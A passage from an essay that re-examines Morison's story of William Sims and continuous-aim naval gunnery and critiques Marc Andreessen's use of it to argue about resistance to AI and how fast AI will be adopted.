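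Morison was less fair about Fiske's character. He suggested that Fiske lacked the sense of social necessity that would have made him fight for his gun sight, yet Fiske went over his captain's head to get a second trial. Hone (2013), a retired member of the Naval War College faculty, makes a related complaint in *A WWI Naval Officer's Story*, his review of Morison's 1942 biography of Sims. He finds the book truthful about Sims but thinks it pays too little attention to his contemporaries, Fiske above all. He quotes the naval writer Wayne Hughes, who said that Fiske measured everything he did by whether it made the Navy readier to fight.

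### Sims's friends in the Navy

Armstrong revised his own story in 2013, when he spoke to an audience that included many generals and admirals. In *Military Innovation*, on the USNI Blog, he says the version he told the year before was probably how Sims would have told it, but that letters and reports from the time show Sims "wasn't exactly alone".

George Remey, the admiral commanding on the Asiatic station, endorsed each of Sims's reports favourably when he forwarded it, and brought Sims onto his staff in an invented job that left him free to study whatever he liked. Philip Alger, an ordnance expert who advised the Bureau of Ordnance, wrote to tell Sims who there supported and opposed him. To keep Sims out of trouble, Alger also published under his own name an article the two had worked on. When Roosevelt suggested Sims as inspector, the decision fell to Henry Taylor, who had the authority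 to issue the orders as chief of the Bureau of Navigation. Nearly all of Taylor's senior officers advised against the appointment, but he sided with his junior officers, who nearly all favoured it. He then protected Sims for the first few years, while the new methods were still being proven.

Hone's review adds that Sims was friends with Niblack and knew he was about to leave the inspector's post. Sims consulted another friend, Albert Key, before writing to Roosevelt. On this account, the letter looks more like a well-timed bid for a job the Navy had already created than a desperate appeal.

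Roosevelt's first reaction was also milder than the legend suggests. In December 1901 someone condensed Sims's criticisms into eight pages, which the Theodore Roosevelt Center catalogues as *Brief summary of Lieut. Sims' criticisms* (1901). The same day, William Cowles, a naval officer married to Roosevelt's sister, returned Sims's letter and memo to the President. According to the archive's summary of his covering note, *Letter from William S. Cowles to Theodore Roosevelt* (1901), Cowles thought Sims an alarmist but wanted him encouraged. Ten days later, in *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to William Sowden Sims* (1901), Roosevelt told Sims he was too pessimistic about American ships and thanked him for his suggestions.

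Morison described the force that broke the deadlock as "removed from and unidentified with" the society it changed. Roosevelt stood above the bureaus, but he fits this description poorly because he already knew the Navy. He had been Assistant Secretary of the Navy, and Hone says that in that post he read and valued the reports Sims sent from Paris. He consulted a naval officer about Sims's complaints and relied on an admiral to make the appointment and defend it.

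Even so, the insiders had not managed the reform without Roosevelt. Remey's endorsements didn't get Sims's reports a fair hearing. Alger could tell Sims what the Bureau of Ordnance was thinking but couldn't change its mind, and Niblack, after his time as inspector, was still warning that the Navy had fallen behind. Taylor might have chosen Sims without prompting, but with nearly all his senior officers opposed, a president's suggestion must have made the choice easier. Morison's claim survives in a weaker form, well short of Mahan's view that no service can reform itself. Pressure from above was probably needed in 1902, and it worked because people inside the Navy were ready to use it.

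The corrections leave Morison's account of the resistance mostly intact. The split in Taylor's office even gives it some support, since the senior men had more invested in the old arrangements, although they may simply have been the ones Sims had insulted. Some accounts still repeat the older story. The scholarly encyclopedia 1914-1918-online describes Sims meeting an obstinate bureaucracy and going straight to Roosevelt, and Wells tells it the same way in *BOOK REVIEW*, his review of Armstrong's book.

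Morison probably knew about most of these allies, since Hone mentions Remey, Key and Taylor while reviewing Morison's biography of Sims, a book of almost 550 pages. For the essay, Morison needed a case simple enough to stand for any society facing change, and a lieutenant opposing a bureau alone suited that purpose better than one with an admiral's support and a friend inside the bureau.

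## How the story entered arguments about the pace of AI adoption

The investor Marc Andreessen simplified the naval story further. He co-created Mosaic, an early web browser, co-founded Netscape, and is now a partner in Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm he co-founded that invests in AI companies. In November 2022, three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he used Morison on the firm's podcast to explain why people resist new technology. In *Why Technology Still Matters with Marc Andreessen*, Andreessen and Smith (2022) talked about status and innovation between discussions of the invention of the bicycle and the moral panic over cars.

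### Andreessen's version of the naval story

Lofgren, who writes about weapons buying, transcribed Andreessen's telling of the story in Acquisition Talk's *A story on how military innovation is stifled*. In Andreessen's account, warships' guns were fixed to a rolling deck and missed at least nine times out of ten, until Sims designed a mechanism that cancelled out the roll and accuracy rose to 90 per cent. Andreessen says every navy should have adopted it at once, but Sims needed 25 years to convince the Americans and the British, and ultimately had to appeal to Roosevelt. He summarises Morison's thesis as "every new technology is a reordering of the power and the status in society". On this view, people resist a new technology because they expect to lose power or status.

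| | Andreessen in 2022 | Morison |
|---|---|---|
| Who devised the method | Sims | Scott, after watching one of his gun pointers; Sims learned it from him |
| How it worked | A mechanism automatically counterbalanced the ship's roll | A man kept the gun on the target by hand, with a faster gear and a usable telescope |
| The gain | From at best 10 per cent accuracy to 90 per cent | 121 hits from 9,500 shots in 1898; later, 15 hits in a minute by one gunner; "3000 per cent" overall |
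| The delay | 25 years | About two years from Sims's first reports to his recall |

Lofgren corrected two of these points. He wrote, correctly, that Scott invented continuous-aim firing. He also wrote that the improvement was much bigger than Andreessen said, because Morison reported 3,000 per cent. The second correction is shakier, because a 31-fold improvement on Andreessen's starting point of 10 per cent would mean about three hits for every shot. Andreessen's 90 per cent isn't in Morison's essay. In the 1902 British results that Niblack published, crews at target practice hit with just under 60 per cent of their shots.

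Lofgren did not question the automatic mechanism, although it changes the story more than the percentages do. An automatic counterbalance would have improved a ship's shooting as soon as it was installed, so any long delay would look like refusal. But continuous-aim firing needed changes to the gear and sights, and a pointer who practised every day. Even a navy full of enthusiasts would have taken time to refit its ships and drill its crews.

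He also left the figure of 25 years uncorrected, though it doesn't fit the dates. Roosevelt was president from September 1901 to March 1909. If Sims had argued for 25 years before appealing to Roosevelt, he would have had to start by 1884, four years after leaving the Naval Academy and fourteen years before Scott's discovery. If the 25 years ran from Sims's first reports in 1900, the Navy would have held out until 1925, but Morison dates the gunnery officer's rise to power aboard ship from 1903. Sims also didn't have to convert the British, because they already had Scott.

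Andreessen is right that status matters in Morison's account, but he misidentifies who stood to lose. He says a hierarchy of gunnery specialists feared that the new method would make them obsolete, and that the Navy had to wait for a new generation to replace them. In Morison's essay, gunnery officers gained from the change, and the people with the most to lose were the designers in Washington and the officers whose standing depended on other work.

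He also makes status explain nearly everything, and leaves out the honest disbelief that Morison documented best.

### Two years or twenty-five

Anyone forecasting the effects of AI has to estimate when a system will be able to do a job and the diffusion lag, which is how long employers will then take to use it widely. Andreessen's error about the lag is large enough to change a forecast completely. With a lag of 25 years, a tool that became usable in 2026 would come into wide use around 2051. If the lag were also caused by a "generational shift", as Andreessen says it was in the Navy, better models would do little to shorten it, because adoption would have to wait for people to retire. With a lag of two years, how fast the models improved would matter much more than anyone's resistance.

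The two figures also lead to different advice. A worker whose occupation will change over 25 years can often finish a career in it, and a school can change what it teaches the next cohort. Two years is less time than many people need to train for a new occupation. A government that expected the change to take 25 years might reasonably put off preparing for large job losses, and would be badly unprepared if it took two.

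However, Morison's two years can't simply replace Andreessen's 25. They end with Roosevelt bringing Sims home, when much of the fleet still had the old gear and untrained crews. Measuring the true diffusion lag would require knowing when most American ships could shoot well, but Morison gives no date for that. The best later score he reports, the fifteen hits in a minute, was achieved by a single gunner about seven years after Scott's discovery.

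Lofgren ended his post by asking whether the story reminded readers of anything today. The one reader who replied on Acquisition Talk said it didn't. The closest case the reader could think of was the American military's hesitation to buy MRAPs, vehicles built to survive mines and ambushes, and the reader suspected that the leadership had been in denial about what kind of wars were coming. One blog comment is very little evidence, but it is a fair challenge to anyone who believes that the services constantly reject obvious improvements, since that person should be able to name some recent ones.

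### What Andreessen says about AI's critics

Few writers on modern AI name Morison, and the clearest case is again Andreessen. In the 2023 Huberman Lab podcast episode *Marc Andreessen*, the Stanford neurobiologist Andrew Huberman asked him why people are so afraid of new technologies. Andreessen said he had tried to understand this for a long time and finally found a good model in Morison's *Men, Machines, and Modern Times*. The model has three stages, and in the first, people ignore the new technology. Then they give rational arguments for why it can't work, or can't ever be cheap or fast enough. When those arguments fail, they turn to name-calling and say that the technology is evil and its makers are reckless.

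Huberman suggested that AI had already jumped to the second and third stages. Andreessen agreed, saying AI was "speed running" the progression. He said it had a prehistory of some eighty years, but to most people it seemed to go in one step from not working at all to working incredibly well. In his view, anyone who tried it for five minutes could see that it would change everything, so the name-calling began almost at once.

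The stages come from Morison, who used them to describe how Washington treated Sims. Andreessen treats them as a law, saying that in Morison's view this is "the forever pattern" and that nothing would change even if the whole world learned about it. Morison was more hopeful, and ended his essay by presenting the adaptive society as something worth trying to build.

The name-calling also differs in the two cases. Sims's opponents called him an egotist and a falsifier of evidence because they thought his method didn't work and he was lying about it. Many of AI's critics say that AI will work so well that it will be dangerous, which nobody in Morison's account said about continuous-aim firing. Good scores at target practice were a strong reply to the Bureau of Ordnance, but a demonstration that AI is powerful doesn't reassure someone who fears its power, and may well make the fear more reasonable.

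Some of those critics helped to invent the technology, which is a problem for the status theory. Andreessen told Huberman that specialists in a new technology gain status and specialists in the old way of doing things lose it, so AI researchers should be the last people to object to AI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, from June 2023, he explained these critics differently. Nuclear physicists, he said, were very good at physics and "catastrophically bad" at predicting its effects on society, and AI's inventors might be no better. That could be true, but it is an argument about whether the critics are right, not about their status, and Andreessen would have to win it on the evidence.

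In that interview he described a similar progression from his own career, though he didn't mention Morison. Outsiders dismissed what he and his colleagues were building as trivial for the first fifteen or twenty years, then began to call it evil. With that experience, he could easily have recognised himself in Sims. He called the movement against AI "hysterical" and worried that it had reached lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

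He also conceded a point that fits badly with the three stages. When his team launched its web browser, people asked about cybercrime, hacking and stolen credit card numbers. "You know what? That all happened," he told Stratechery. He still thinks the internet has been a gigantic advance, and he may be right. But those early critics' rational arguments against a new technology were correct, and someone who had classified them as stage two would have had no reason to look into computer security.

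Andreessen's explanation of the resistance has varied with the occasion. In 2023 he told Pethokoukis, in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, that most people like technology and that the resistance comes from elites, including journalists, officials and activists. He thought they were treating AI as they had treated nuclear power. These elites differ from the resisters in Morison's essay, who built or used the guns themselves. A journalist who writes against AI may have a status to protect, but he doesn't have the direct control over a hospital's use of AI that the chief of the Bureau of Ordnance had over gunsights when he refused to change one.

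In January 2024 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Marc Andreessen who would gain and who would lose status because of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Andreessen could easily have cited Morison in reply, but he didn't. In Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (2024), he said that research so far showed AI helping average workers more than highly skilled ones. He added that questions of this kind are often zero-sum, but here a lot of people might get better at what they do. Top performers could still lose some status, since their lead shrinks when everyone else improves. But Andreessen presented the change as good news, whereas a few months earlier he had described a war over status to Huberman.

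He was also less sure in that conversation that AI would spread quickly. He said it wouldn't destroy all the jobs because that would be illegal, given how many jobs require a licence. Doctors' licensing and teachers' unions, among other things, could "basically outlaw" AI in healthcare and education. This comes closer to Morison than most of what he says about hysteria, because a licensed profession has something to lose and some power to prevent the change. It also implies that AI will spread fast among programmers, who need no licence, and slowly among doctors, so a single figure for how long society takes to adopt AI would be of little use.

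According to the summary of a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), Andreessen argued that AI's utopians and its doomers are both "too optimistic about the pace of change", because the world is messy and has eight billion people in it. This is compatible with his claim about "speed running", since people can form an opinion about AI in five minutes and still take years to reorganise their work around it.

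In June 2026, Andreessen gave another explanation in *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026), tracing common fears about technology to a misunderstanding of how innovation creates opportunity. Somebody can explain AI to critics who misunderstand it, but that won't help if they understand it well and are defending their position. If a licensing law is in the way, a legislature has to change it. Andreessen may think that all three causes apply in different places, which is plausible, but then Morison's pattern is only one part of his explanation, and he hasn't said how large a part.

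His firm, a16z, has invested in AI companies and lists announcements of such investments with his name on them. His theory is that people judge a technology by how it will affect their status and, ultimately, their money. That would apply to investors who praise AI as much as to professionals who object to it, though it wouldn't make either group wrong.

### Delay among willing people

Things other than resistance can also hold back a new technology. Suppose a team of programmers takes up AI eagerly and writes twice as much code. Somebody still has to check it, test it with the rest of the program and decide whether to release it to customers. Some of the extra code may not be worth releasing. The team is like a ship that fires twice as often but doesn't necessarily hit more targets.

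Resistance could still play a part later. A senior engineer who dislikes AI-written code might let it sit for a week before reading it, and in the firm's records his delay would look the same as an overloaded colleague's. To tell the two delays apart, someone would have to watch the reviewers at work or compare how long they take to review similar changes written with and without AI.

An order from the top, like the one that brought Sims home, could overrule the first engineer, but it wouldn't give the second engineer more time. The firm could free up time by hiring reviewers, letting AI do some of the checking, or deciding that some changes don't need a second reader. Any of these would mean redesigning how the work gets done, which takes time even when everybody is willing.

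Scott probably had the same problem on his ships. Once a pointer no longer had to wait for the ship's roll, he could fire as soon as the gun was ready, so the loaders had to keep up with him. This may be why Scott also invented his "loading teacher". A slow loading crew would have held back the new gunnery without opposing it.
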